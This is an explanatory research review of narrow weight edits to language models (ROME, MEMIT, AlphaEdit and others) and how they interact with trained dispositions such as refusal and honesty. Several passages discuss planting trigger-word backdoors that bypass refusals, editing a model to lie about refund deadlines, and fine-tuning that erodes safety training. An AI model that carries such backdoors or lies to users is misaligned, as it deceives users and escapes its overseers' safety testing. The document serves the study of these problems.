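# When narrow edits to a language model's weights conflict with its trained dispositions

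## What a narrow edit is and what it can conflict with

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its abilities lie in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. GPT-2 XL, a small model that many editing researchers use, has 1.5 billion of them. A narrow edit is a small change to these weights meant to alter one fact, judgment or response and leave the rest alone. A developer might use one to correct an outdated answer or block a harmful one without retraining the model, and an attacker might use one to plant a falsehood. In either case, the rest of the network keeps what it learned before, which may contradict the edit.

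### Layers and training

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. Both parts add their output to the hidden state, so the state after layer l is h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l), where a(l) is the attention output and m(l) is the feed-forward output. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a probability for every possible next token. Because every layer adds to the same hidden state, a change made at one layer reaches every later layer.

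A language model is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and it gains most of its factual knowledge. A pretrained model makes a poor assistant because it simply continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training then fine-tunes the model on chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions, and uses reinforcement learning to reward outputs that people or automated graders prefer. The resulting model answers questions, declines some requests and keeps a consistent manner. Both stages adjust the same weights, and nothing marks which weights help recall a city and which help produce a refusal.

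### Feed-forward layers as memory

Most editing methods rely on an interpretation of the feed-forward part, which consists of two matrices (tables of weights) with a simple non-linear function between them. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and that the matching row of the second is a value that the layer adds to the hidden state when the key responds. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, took the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in a late layer responded to text about television shows, and one in the first layer responded to fragments ending in the word "substitutes".

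A typical input activated hundreds of keys in a layer at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every value in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also calls the key-value account "one interpretation" of these layers. Still, the account suggested an experiment, because if a fact is a value that a key retrieves, one could swap the value.

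### ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of editing a model to name baseball instead of basketball as Michael Jordan's sport. Locate-then-edit methods make such an edit by picking one or more layers and computing a compact change to their weights.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method for narrow edits, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng and colleagues chose where to edit by causal tracing, which runs the model on a factual prompt three times. The first run is normal. The second adds noise to the subject's name, which makes the right answer less likely. The third keeps the noise but restores one hidden state to its value from the first run. If restoring that state brings the right answer back, the state carries information that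 the answer depends on. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. The feed-forward layers contributed far more to this recovery than attention did.

The edit itself takes three steps:

1. Find the key. ROME runs the model on "Michael Jordan" after a series of short random texts and averages the activity inside the chosen feed-forward layer at the last token of the name.
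2. Find the value. An optimiser searches for an output vector that makes "baseball" likely as the sport, while the model's continuations of "Michael Jordan is a" stay close to what they were.
3. Write the pair into the layer's second matrix, so that the key now retrieves the new value with as little disturbance to other stored pairs as possible. The change has rank one, meaning that a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row produces all of it.

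ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that editing "the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle."

MEMIT, the mass-editing paper's method, computes thousands of edits together and spreads each one roughly evenly over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, these are layers 3 to 8. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the prompts used in the edits, compared with 21.0% when ROME was applied to the same facts one after another.

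*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a safeguard for existing knowledge. It estimates which directions in the layer's input the keys of that knowledge occupy, usually from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and removes every component of the planned change that would respond to those directions. In theory, the old keys still retrieve exactly the old values, but in practice the method treats directions of very low activity as empty. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, also call the guarantee local to the sample used for the estimate. Because that sample consists of encyclopaedic facts, the proof does not cover habits such as refusing dangerous requests.

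### Two contrasts: LoRA and outside memories

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each original weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA in place of W. On GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, a rank of one or two was enough where the full matrix had rank 12,288. The change has a similar form to ROME's, but ROME computes its numbers for one association at one chosen place, whereas LoRA learns them from training examples, usually across many layers. These numbers can encode anything the examples have in common, so a low-rank change may have very broad effects.

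Other methods leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE, as *HoReN* (2026) describes it, keeps an external lookup table that pairs a stored hidden state with a replacement, and swaps in the replacement when a new input comes close enough to the stored state. SERAC, from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), stores the edits themselves in an external memory and treats the base model as a black box. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies one feed-forward matrix, writes all edits into the copy, and trains a router to select the original or the copy for each question.

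These methods never remove the old knowledge. *PRISM Edit* (2026) points out that the matching step determines whether the model gives the edited answer or the old one, and matching can fail when a prompt is reworded. In Wang and colleagues' tests of single edits on Llama-2-7B, GRACE scored 0.99 on the edit's own prompt and 0.36 on rephrasings, while WISE scored 0.98 and 0.92. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds another family of methods, in which a separate trained network predicts the weight change. MEND is the usual example.

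### Three ways to score an edit

Researchers judge an edit by three standard measures. Edit success (also called efficacy or reliability) tests whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used to make the edit, such as completing "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". Paraphrase success (generalization) tests whether it also does so when the question is worded differently, such as "What sport does he play professionally?" Locality (specificity, or the neighbourhood score) tests whether answers to prompts that the edit should not affect stay the same. For example, the model should still say that Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson play basketball.

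CounterFact, the test set that came with ROME, has 21,919 false statements for this purpose. An edit counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. This rule is lenient because some third answer may be more probable than either. For the locality score, the true answer must remain more probable than the new one when the model is tested on neighbouring subjects. Meng and colleagues obtained the following percentages on 7,500 of these edits to GPT-2 XL.

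| | Unedited model | ROME | Fine-tuning of one layer | The same, with a limit on weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 22.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| Paraphrase success | 24.7 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 48.7 |
| Locality | 78.1 | 75.4 | 40.4 | 70.3 |

All three methods look near perfect on the first row. After unrestricted fine-tuning, however, the model also gave the new answer for most neighbouring subjects, and after restricted fine-tuning it often failed to give the new answer when the prompt was reworded.

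Locality scores depend heavily on which neighbouring facts the tester picks. On zsRE, an older question-answering dataset that draws its unrelated questions from a wide pool of facts, every method in the ROME paper scored within about a point of the unedited model, so the scores did not reveal any damage to facts close to the edited one.

None of the three measures covers an edit's consequences. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that makes Lyon the capital of France. A coherent model would then stop placing the Eiffel Tower in France's capital. Such a change in related facts or behaviour is called a ripple effect, whether it happens or only should. Ren and colleagues score ripple effects with a fourth measure, portability, and note that many studies leave it out.

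### What a disposition is

A disposition is a tendency that training has made general enough to show across many situations. Honesty towards the user is one. Refusing to help with a poisoning is another, if the model refuses in both English and Turkish, and whether the request is blunt or set inside a short story. ROME edits facts that have a subject, a relation and an object, and the editor can look for a key at the subject's name in the prompt. A disposition has no such name, and requests with no words in common can trigger it.

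A disposition is, by definition, general across situations. That it is also spread across the network is a separate claim about the weights, namely that many layers each contribute part of the behaviour and no small set of weights produces it alone. A disposition could conceivably be general without being spread out, as in a model that refuses in every language because of a single switch in a middle layer.

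One test, based on causal tracing, uses two requests in nearly the same words, a dangerous one that the model refuses and a harmless one that it answers. Researchers can copy hidden states from the dangerous request's run into the harmless one's, one site at a time, and count how often the answer turns into a refusal. If one site is enough, the signal for refusal passes through a narrow point. A second test restores a post-trained model's earlier weights one layer at a time and measures refusals on a wide range of requests. Refusals should decline gradually as more layers are restored if the disposition is spread out, but disappear once a particular layer is restored if it sits in that layer alone.

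Removing part of a network to find where a disposition is stored can mislead whether or not the behavior changes. Networks often do the same work in several places, so testers who remove one part may see no change unless they remove the others too. Finding the right place also doesn't guarantee that an edit there will work. Even for facts, according to the post *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, Hase and colleagues found that an edit's success did not correlate with whether it targeted the layer where the fact seemed to be stored. Researchers have to measure where a particular disposition is stored.

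### Three kinds of conflict

In the simplest case, an edited fact contradicts pretrained knowledge. The pretraining data described Jordan as a basketball player thousands of times, and the model also learned from it about the Chicago Bulls, the championships and the shoes. The edit changes one association and leaves the others, which still imply basketball. The conflict remains one with pretraining even if the model was later trained as an assistant, because post-training had little to do with Jordan.

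An edited judgment or behaviour may instead contradict a post-trained disposition. Suppose post-training has made a model honest with customers, and someone then edits it to approve of lying about refund deadlines. The edit contradicts a tendency that the model shows in thousands of other settings. *CounterMoral* (2026) comes close to this case. It applied ROME to moral judgments, using the last token of the phrase that names an action where ROME would normally use the last token of the name of a person or place. But its main experiments used GPT-2 XL, which was only pretrained, so the edited judgments could contradict only whatever moral leanings the model had absorbed from web text, not a post-trained disposition.

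Editing the facts a model uses for a behaviour is different from editing the behaviour itself. The post on alignment gives the example of a chatbot whose owner wants to stop it from helping poisoners, and so scrambles everything it knows about poisonous mushrooms. A model with the goal of causing harm could still persuade users to forage carelessly, or get the missing facts from a document in the conversation. It is a strong assumption that the model has a goal of its own, but the distinction holds without it. A model that complies too readily with dangerous requests will still do so after it has forgotten one subject.

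An edit can also conflict with a disposition only when a trigger is present, meaning a word or context that switches on a behaviour the model does not otherwise show. For example, an attacker might edit a model so that it still refuses dangerous requests unless the prompt contains a certain nonsense word. The edit has to override the disposition only on the few inputs that contain the word. An ordinary safety test would not include that word, so it would not detect the change. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that used editing methods to plant backdoors of this kind.

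The conflict between an edited fact and pretrained knowledge is by far the best studied. Cheng and colleagues built 254 configurations of models, editing methods and later fine-tuning, all with edits from the factual datasets CounterFact and zsRE. Luo and colleagues studied models with up to 123 billion weights, also using factual questions, in economics, physics, history and biology. Much of the remaining work uses GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have no assistant training for an edit to conflict with. Results about facts may carry over to dispositions, but showing this requires a separate argument or experiment, because the editing methods rely on a named subject and the standard scores rely on a single right answer.

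### Four possible outcomes

Some edits fail from the start. On Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, 2,000 AlphaEdit edits raised edit success only from 46% to 49%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the model's fused weight matrices disrupted the method's search for the right key. When an edit does work at first, four things can happen, and more than one can happen to the same edit.

A narrow edit may hold. Suppose a museum edits its guide model to give a new closing time of six o'clock. If the edit holds, visitors get that answer however they phrase the question, next month as well as today, and the model's answers about other museums in town don't change. Evidence that an edit has held must include tests with reworded questions and tests repeated over time, and preferably tests after further training.

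The edit may revert. The model may answer "six" to the edited question but give an answer based on "five" when a visitor asks whether there is time for a coffee after the tour. Fine-tuning the model on a batch of new museum brochures may also bring "five" back everywhere. Reversion strictly means that the original answer returns. Erasure is broader and means that the edit is lost, whether the fine-tuned model goes back to "five" or gives a new answer such as "seven". Cheng and colleagues classify edits after fine-tuning as stable, erased, impossible or emergent. Emergent edits fail at first but begin to work after training on unrelated data.

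Spillover is an unwanted change in behaviour that the edit was not meant to affect. For example, a locksmiths' supplier might edit a model to explain how to open one particular lock, and the model might then also explain how to break into other people's cars. When the edit changes a fact, spillover tends to affect closely related facts first. An edit that changes one basketball player's sport to baseball, for instance, can make the model say that every basketball player plays baseball. Spillover differs from a ripple effect only in that the change should not follow from the edit, and people will disagree about which changes should follow when the edit concerns a moral judgment.

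Finally, the edit may destabilise the model. For example, after a correction to one politician's date of birth, the model might answer every question by repeating the same word, or it might still write fluently but no longer be able to add. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that a single ROME edit can disable a model, and that MEMIT is more robust, though it also degrades the model as edits accumulate. The standard scores can miss this damage. When Suresh and Hariharan repeated AlphaEdit's experiments, they got the same edit success that Fang and colleagues had reported, about 99%, but the edited models often generated incoherent text. They could not tell whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this.

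The same study provides limited evidence that factual edits can affect a disposition. It continued to 10,000 edits and tracked scores on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama 3 8B's score held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. Over the same run, its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, so the lost refusals look more like part of a general breakdown than a conflict between particular facts and a particular disposition.

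## Theory: why an edit spreads, fails to spread or is undone

A narrow edit can immediately affect too many inputs or too few, and later training can undo it. The algebra of the weight change explains much about which inputs an edit affects, and researchers have tested this explanation on edited facts that contradict pretraining. Theories of how trained behaviour is lost address fine-tuning on whole datasets, and their evidence comes mostly from models that lose their safety training. Applying these theories to a single edit therefore requires extrapolation.

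### Deriving the rank-one update

ROME treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as a memory. For an input with key k, the layer outputs the value Wk. Put all the stored keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best least-squares fit, meaning that no other matrix brings WK closer to V. They then look for a new matrix Ŵ that fits the old pairs as well as possible while sending the new key k\* exactly to the new value v\*:

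minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

Because W was the best fit, the error of Ŵ on the old pairs equals the error of W plus ‖(Ŵ − W)K‖². The problem therefore amounts to changing the outputs for stored keys as little as possible. The solution takes four steps:

1. Attach the constraint with a vector of multipliers Λ and set the derivative to zero. This gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ.
2. The original W satisfies the same equation without the constraint, WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtract it and write C for KKᵀ, which leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ.
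3. Multiply by the inverse of C to get Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.
4. Put this into the constraint Ŵk\* = v\* and solve for Λ, which is (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The finished update is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The column v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the output the editor wants and the layer's current output. The row (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ determines which inputs receive that change. C records how strongly each pair of entries in the stored keys is active together. Nobody can list every key a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

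For any other input with key k, the layer's output changes by (v\* − Wk\*) multiplied by a single number:

s(k) = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

This number is the input's overlap with the edit, and it equals 1 for the edited key. Every input receives the same change, scaled by its overlap.

### A worked case in two dimensions

Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns each key unchanged. The editor wants the key k\* = (1, 0) to give v\* = (0, 1). Before the edit, the layer gives (1, 0), so the gap is (−1, 1), and the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

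| Key | Output before | Output after | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | 60% |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0% |

When C is the identity, overlap is geometric similarity to k\*. A realistic C shifts the change away from directions that the stored keys use a lot and toward directions they use less. Suppose C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the stored keys use the first direction more, and let the edited key be (0.6, 0.8). The key (1, 0) then receives 21% of the change, compared with 60% under the identity, while the key (0, 1) receives 110%, compared with 80%.

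An edit unavoidably disturbs the stored values. The smallest possible squared change, summed over the stored keys, is ‖v\* − Wk\*‖² / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). With the same C, an edit keyed on the heavily used direction (1, 0) disturbs the stored values four times as much as an equally large edit keyed on (0, 1). An edit whose key resembles what the model computes for many inputs therefore causes a large disturbance, however carefully it is calculated.

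### How overlap causes both failures

Suppose the edit changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, and later layers switch their answer once more than half of the change arrives. A rewording of the question with the key (0.3, 0.95) receives 30% of the change, so the answer stays "basketball", which is a failure of paraphrase success. A question about a different player with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60%, so the answer becomes "baseball", which is a failure of locality. Both failures result from how much each input's key overlaps with the edited key. A stronger edit would correct the answer to the rewording, but it would also change the answers for more of the other players. No edit strength can get both right as long as an unrelated input overlaps more than a paraphrase does.

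Real models have no fixed threshold, because later layers transform the change in non-linear ways, but the arithmetic still explains some of ROME's known behaviour. ROME takes its key at the end of the subject's name, before the model has read the rest of the prompt. "Michael Jordan was born in" therefore has the same key as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and receives the whole change. Whether the model still gives the same birthplace depends on v\*, so ROME's search for v\* is also designed to preserve how the model continues "Michael Jordan is a".

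A question about the Bulls' most famous guard doesn't contain his name, so the edit's key may not appear. The one-way edit of the Space Needle fails for the same reason, since a prompt that starts from Seattle's landmark doesn't contain the words "Space Needle" for the edit to match.

A model does not always retrieve a fact at the last token of the subject's name, so an edit keyed to that token could also miss the retrieval step. In Meng and colleagues' causal traces, the first word of "Windows Media Player" triggered recall of the product's maker, and recall of Mitsubishi Electric's Tokyo headquarters did not depend on the word "Electric".

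Keys of different subjects overlap partly because the subjects share features. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) gives the example of changing Chrome's developer from Google to Apple. Part of Chrome's key identifies Chrome, but other parts reflect that it is a proper noun or a web browser, and those parts carry the edit to other names. If Chrome's key were (0.8, 0.6, 0) and Firefox's were (0.8, 0, 0.6), with the first entry representing what they share and C the identity, Firefox would receive 64% of Chrome's edit. If the editor dropped the shared entry before computing the update, Chrome would still receive the whole edit and Firefox would receive none of it.

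Park and colleagues do this with 10,000 entities. They compute the entities' keys, find the directions in which nearly all of them are active, and subtract those directions from the key of the entity they want to edit. They also confine the change in the output to two directions, one that makes the new answer more likely and one that makes the old answer less likely. On Llama 3, GPT-J and Qwen2.5, the method preserved unrelated facts much better than AlphaEdit did, with no loss of edit success. The gain supports the overlap account, although the restriction on the output may explain some of it.

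### What AlphaEdit's projection guarantees

MEMIT minimises the sum of two errors, ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖², where K₁ and V₁ are the keys and values for the new facts and K₀ and V₀ are those to preserve. The edit can therefore slightly distort old knowledge when that makes the new facts fit better.

AlphaEdit replaces this compromise with a restriction. It lets the edit respond only to the null space of the preserved keys, meaning the directions in which none of them has any component. K₀ has 100,000 columns, so Fang and colleagues work with the much smaller matrix K₀K₀ᵀ, which has the same null space. They compute its eigenvectors, discard those with eigenvalues above 0.01, and build a projection matrix P from the rest. Since PK₀ = 0, any change of the form ΔP satisfies

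(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀

This holds however large Δ is, although the cut-off of 0.01 makes it approximate.

Projection can protect one key but disturb another that the edit previously left unchanged. In the two-dimensional case, k\* = (1, 0) and the target stay the same, but the editor now protects the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to receive 60% of the change. The edit can then use only the direction at right angles to that key, (0.8, −0.6). If the edited key must still receive the full change, the protected key receives 0%, but the unprotected key (0, 1) goes from 0% to −75%. If the editor protects (0, 1) as well, no direction remains and the edit becomes impossible.

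A real layer has thousands of directions, so there is far more room for edits, but the guarantee has the same limits. It covers only the keys in the sample and combinations of them. Facts from earlier edits get weaker protection, because AlphaEdit only adds a penalty for disturbing them. Suresh and Hariharan point out that the guarantee also depends on the method finding the right key for the subject. They add that the null space is finite and computed once, which fits the decline they saw after about 5,000 edits.

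Edits damage neighbouring facts much earlier. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, Fang and colleagues measured a locality score of 67.9% for AlphaEdit and 51.6% for MEMIT, compared with 89.5% before editing. AlphaEdit clearly does less damage than MEMIT, but a drop of more than 20 points is hard to reconcile with the idea that it leaves existing knowledge unchanged, unless most of the damage is to keys that the Wikipedia sample doesn't represent well.

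### The elasticity theorem

None of this algebra involves further training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024, presented at the ACL conference in 2025), Ji, Wang and colleagues try to explain why a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. They call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

Their argument treats a language model as a compressor of text. A model that gives a passage a probability of one in eight can encode it in three bits, so better prediction means shorter codes. Training on several datasets then becomes a problem of compressing them all with one code. The derivation needs several assumptions:

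- All text consists of binary tokens, so a dataset forms a tree in which each path is a response and each branch has a probability.
- A model captures this tree perfectly down to some depth, which increases with the model's size, and ignores the rest.
- The datasets are independent of each other, and the model learns their average, weighted by size.
- The probabilities at the ends of the branches follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare, with the same parameters for every dataset.

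Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller dataset that perturbs the model. Write k for the ratio |D₁|/|D₂|, l for |D₃|/|D₂|, and γ₁ and γ₂ for the model's normalised compression rates on the first two datasets. The theorem states that as l grows from near zero,

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with both rates positive

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data changes roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, with dataset size as the stiffness. The same force acts on both springs, but the stiffer one stretches much less.

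The two positive signs do not follow from the paper's set-up. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be the rescaled probabilities that the three datasets give to a response, all with the same mean. At l = 0, the rate for dataset j is proportional to the average of Xⱼ[X₃/(kX₁ + X₂) − 1/(k + 1)]. The sum of k times the rate for D₁ and the rate for D₂ is then proportional to the mean of X₃ minus the mean of (kX₁ + X₂)/(k + 1), which is zero because the three means are equal. The rate for D₂ is therefore −k times the rate for D₁. The factor k is correct, but the fit to one dataset must improve while the fit to the other gets worse. The theorem therefore supports a claim about the relative size of the two changes, and the claim that alignment wears off has to rest on the experiments.

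The set-up also does not account for the order of training. It treats the data as one jointly compressed mixture, which is the same whether the safety data came first or last. In practice, the most recent updates to a model that has just been fine-tuned on D₃ all came from D₃. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main theoretical limitation.

### The resistance and rebound experiments

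Ji and colleagues call a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour "resistance". To test for this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets (general instructions, truthful answers and safe answers) and saved each model after each third of the training. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers (forwards) and later versions on earlier versions' answers (backwards). Training backwards gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For the first two versions of Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for the same model on truthful answers.

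The results are impressively consistent, but the two losses come from different target texts. If the earlier version's answers are more predictable, training on them will give a lower loss even without any pull towards pretraining.

"Rebound" is a fine-tuned model's quick return towards its pretrained behaviour when someone trains it in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive examples started the negative training with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline was sharp at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the sharp fall to rebound and the levelling-off to resistance, since the model is by then close to its pretrained behaviour.

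The effect was stronger in larger models (Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and after more pretraining (TinyLlama after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). On film reviews, it also appeared when the negative examples came first. A pull from the pretraining data would produce these trends, but the second round of examples pushed the models in the same direction, so the experiments can't separate the influence of pretraining from that of the examples.

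### Later tests and a rival explanation

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for the pull in ordinary fine-tuning. They measured the gradient size of 15,000 harmless instruction examples, which is how strongly each example would change the weights. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both already safety-trained, on 3,000 of these examples, using those with the largest gradients in one run and those near the median in another.

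Llama complied with 15.1% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on large-gradient examples, compared with 4.9% after fine-tuning on median ones and 3.2% before fine-tuning. The large-gradient examples also left its outputs closer to the pretrained model's, at a statistical distance (KL divergence) of 0.51, compared with 0.68 for the median examples. Qwen showed the same pattern.

This is better evidence for elasticity than the rebound experiments, but it shows a partial return at most. Even after the large-gradient examples, Llama was much closer to its safety-trained version, at a distance of 0.14, than to the pretrained one. Bach and colleagues checked whether the large gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights and found only modest effects (0.18 to 0.41, where 1 is the maximum), all in the last layer. They also note that many of these examples required very short answers from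 models that usually give long ones, so some of the movement may reflect style.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation in which pretraining has no special role. They define an alignment score as the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer, and calculate how one step of fine-tuning changes it. The change has two parts. A driving force depends on whether the new training data resembles the model's acceptable or unacceptable answers. A rebound force depends only on the model's present state, and in the simplest case it is

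−a·N⁺ + (1 − a)·N⁻

where a is the probability of an acceptable answer, and N⁺ and N⁻ measure how narrow the acceptable and unacceptable answers are. Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities, so it equals 1 if there is a single possible answer and 0.1 if there are ten equally likely ones.

Suppose a model answers acceptably 90% of the time and has ten equally likely unacceptable answers. The rebound force is −0.89 if its acceptable answer is always the same refusal, but only −0.08 if it has ten equally likely refusals. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that nearly always gives one fixed harmful answer is pushed back towards good behaviour just as strongly.

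Huang and colleagues tested the effect of narrowness with four sets of refusals, ranging from one fixed sentence to replies in ten styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster during further training, even when compared at the same level of safety. This happened both with harmful data and with Alpaca, a set of general instructions. However, the models had already trained on Alpaca in a warm-up, so training on it again may simply have returned them to their starting point. In another experiment, models that had become broadly misaligned recovered after a few training steps on harmless data.

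They also found that training can leave a trace in a model even after its effect on behaviour has been reversed, which a pull towards pretraining doesn't explain. They trained Gemma 2 2B on safe replies, reversed the training until its safety score was back at the starting level, and measured the probability it assigned to the original safe replies. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.38 before any of this training. After the reversal, it was −1.15 if the safety training had lasted 128 steps and −1.04 if it had lasted 1,024. In separate tests, models with longer initial training relearned the behaviour faster.

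Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the two explanations are compatible. Their own covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and it assumes that the way training on one text affects another stays roughly stable. They could not measure the two forces directly in a large model, so their experiments test only the general pattern.

### Predictions for an edit against a disposition

In the earlier example, someone edits an honest model to approve of lying about refund deadlines. If the edit is rank-one, the overlap formula predicts that it will spread unevenly. Prompts that contain the phrase "refund deadline" receive the full change. "How long do I have to send these shoes back?" may receive so little of it that the model still answers honestly. A question about a payment deadline may overlap enough that the model lies. The model should stay honest on unrelated topics, because the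 edit adds nothing where the overlap is zero.

To change honesty everywhere, the editor would need a key that nearly all conversations share, and editing such a key does the most damage to the model. A rank-one edit to a disposition should therefore be either local or damaging. This prediction does not extend to LoRA, which makes learned changes across many layers. It also doesn't cover whether later layers, which still have their original weights, would counteract the edit.

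With AlphaEdit, someone could add keys from honest conversations to the preserved set, but adding too many would remove the directions the edit needs.

Elasticity applies only after further training, so it cannot explain why a model with unchanged weights lies in reply to one wording and tells the truth in reply to another. Even after further training, the theorem depends on dataset size, which has no clear value for an edit made as one calculated weight change. Taken loosely, elasticity predicts that further training should tend to undo an edited fact that contradicts pretraining, or a safety patch that adds a refusal, because both oppose the larger body of data. But an edit that removes a refusal moves the model back towards its pretrained behaviour, so further training should leave it in place or even extend it.

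The direction of the edit matters less in Huang and colleagues' account. An edit that produces one fixed response is extremely narrow, so it should be easy to reverse whether it adds a refusal or removes one. An experiment could compare the two ideas by editing a refusal out of a safety-trained model, fine-tuning it on harmless, unrelated text, and counting how often the refusal returns. The fine-tuning text should contain no refusals and none of the model's earlier training examples, since either could restore the old behaviour directly.

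## Measurements inside the model: where a trained disposition sits

Whether a narrow edit can change a disposition depends partly on how widely the disposition is spread through the network. A small change could remove a disposition that a few components produce, but if post-training spreads it across every layer, the unedited layers may keep producing the old behaviour. Most of the evidence concerns one post-trained disposition, the refusal of harmful requests. These studies measure refusal or alter it directly, and few test how an ordinary narrow edit affects it.

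### How widely post-training changes the weights

Post-training changes weights throughout the network. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged, but the rest were scattered over nearly every matrix in every layer. The changes also had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, whereas a ROME edit has rank one. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

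These figures cover everything the models learned in post-training, which for several models was mainly mathematics. They don't show which of the changed weights a particular disposition depends on.

### Moving refusal between models

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested this for refusal by transplanting weights. They used two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Each pair had a safety-trained model and a counterpart with the same architecture but without that safety training. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into its counterpart and counted by hand how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. The test used only requests that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered, so copying all the weights should restore nearly every refusal.

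The largest test used a 28-layer pair, with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones chosen in a similar way.

| Weights copied from the safety-trained model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| Feed-forward, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| Both, first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Both, second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| Feed-forward, layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |

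Feed-forward weights restored 61 refusals and attention weights restored 8, and smaller tests on both pairs showed the same pattern. Part of the gap may be due to size, because the feed-forward parts of these models contain at least four times as many weights. Neither part alone restored all the refusals, and even if the 61 and the 8 did not overlap, about 30 others would still require some combination of the two.

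Feed-forward neurons also depend on attention to compare words. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that, on their own, these neurons can only transform and stabilise safety signals already in the hidden state. The hybrid with copied feed-forward weights still had its counterpart's attention weights, which suggests that those attention weights could already gather much of the information needed to recognise a harmful request.

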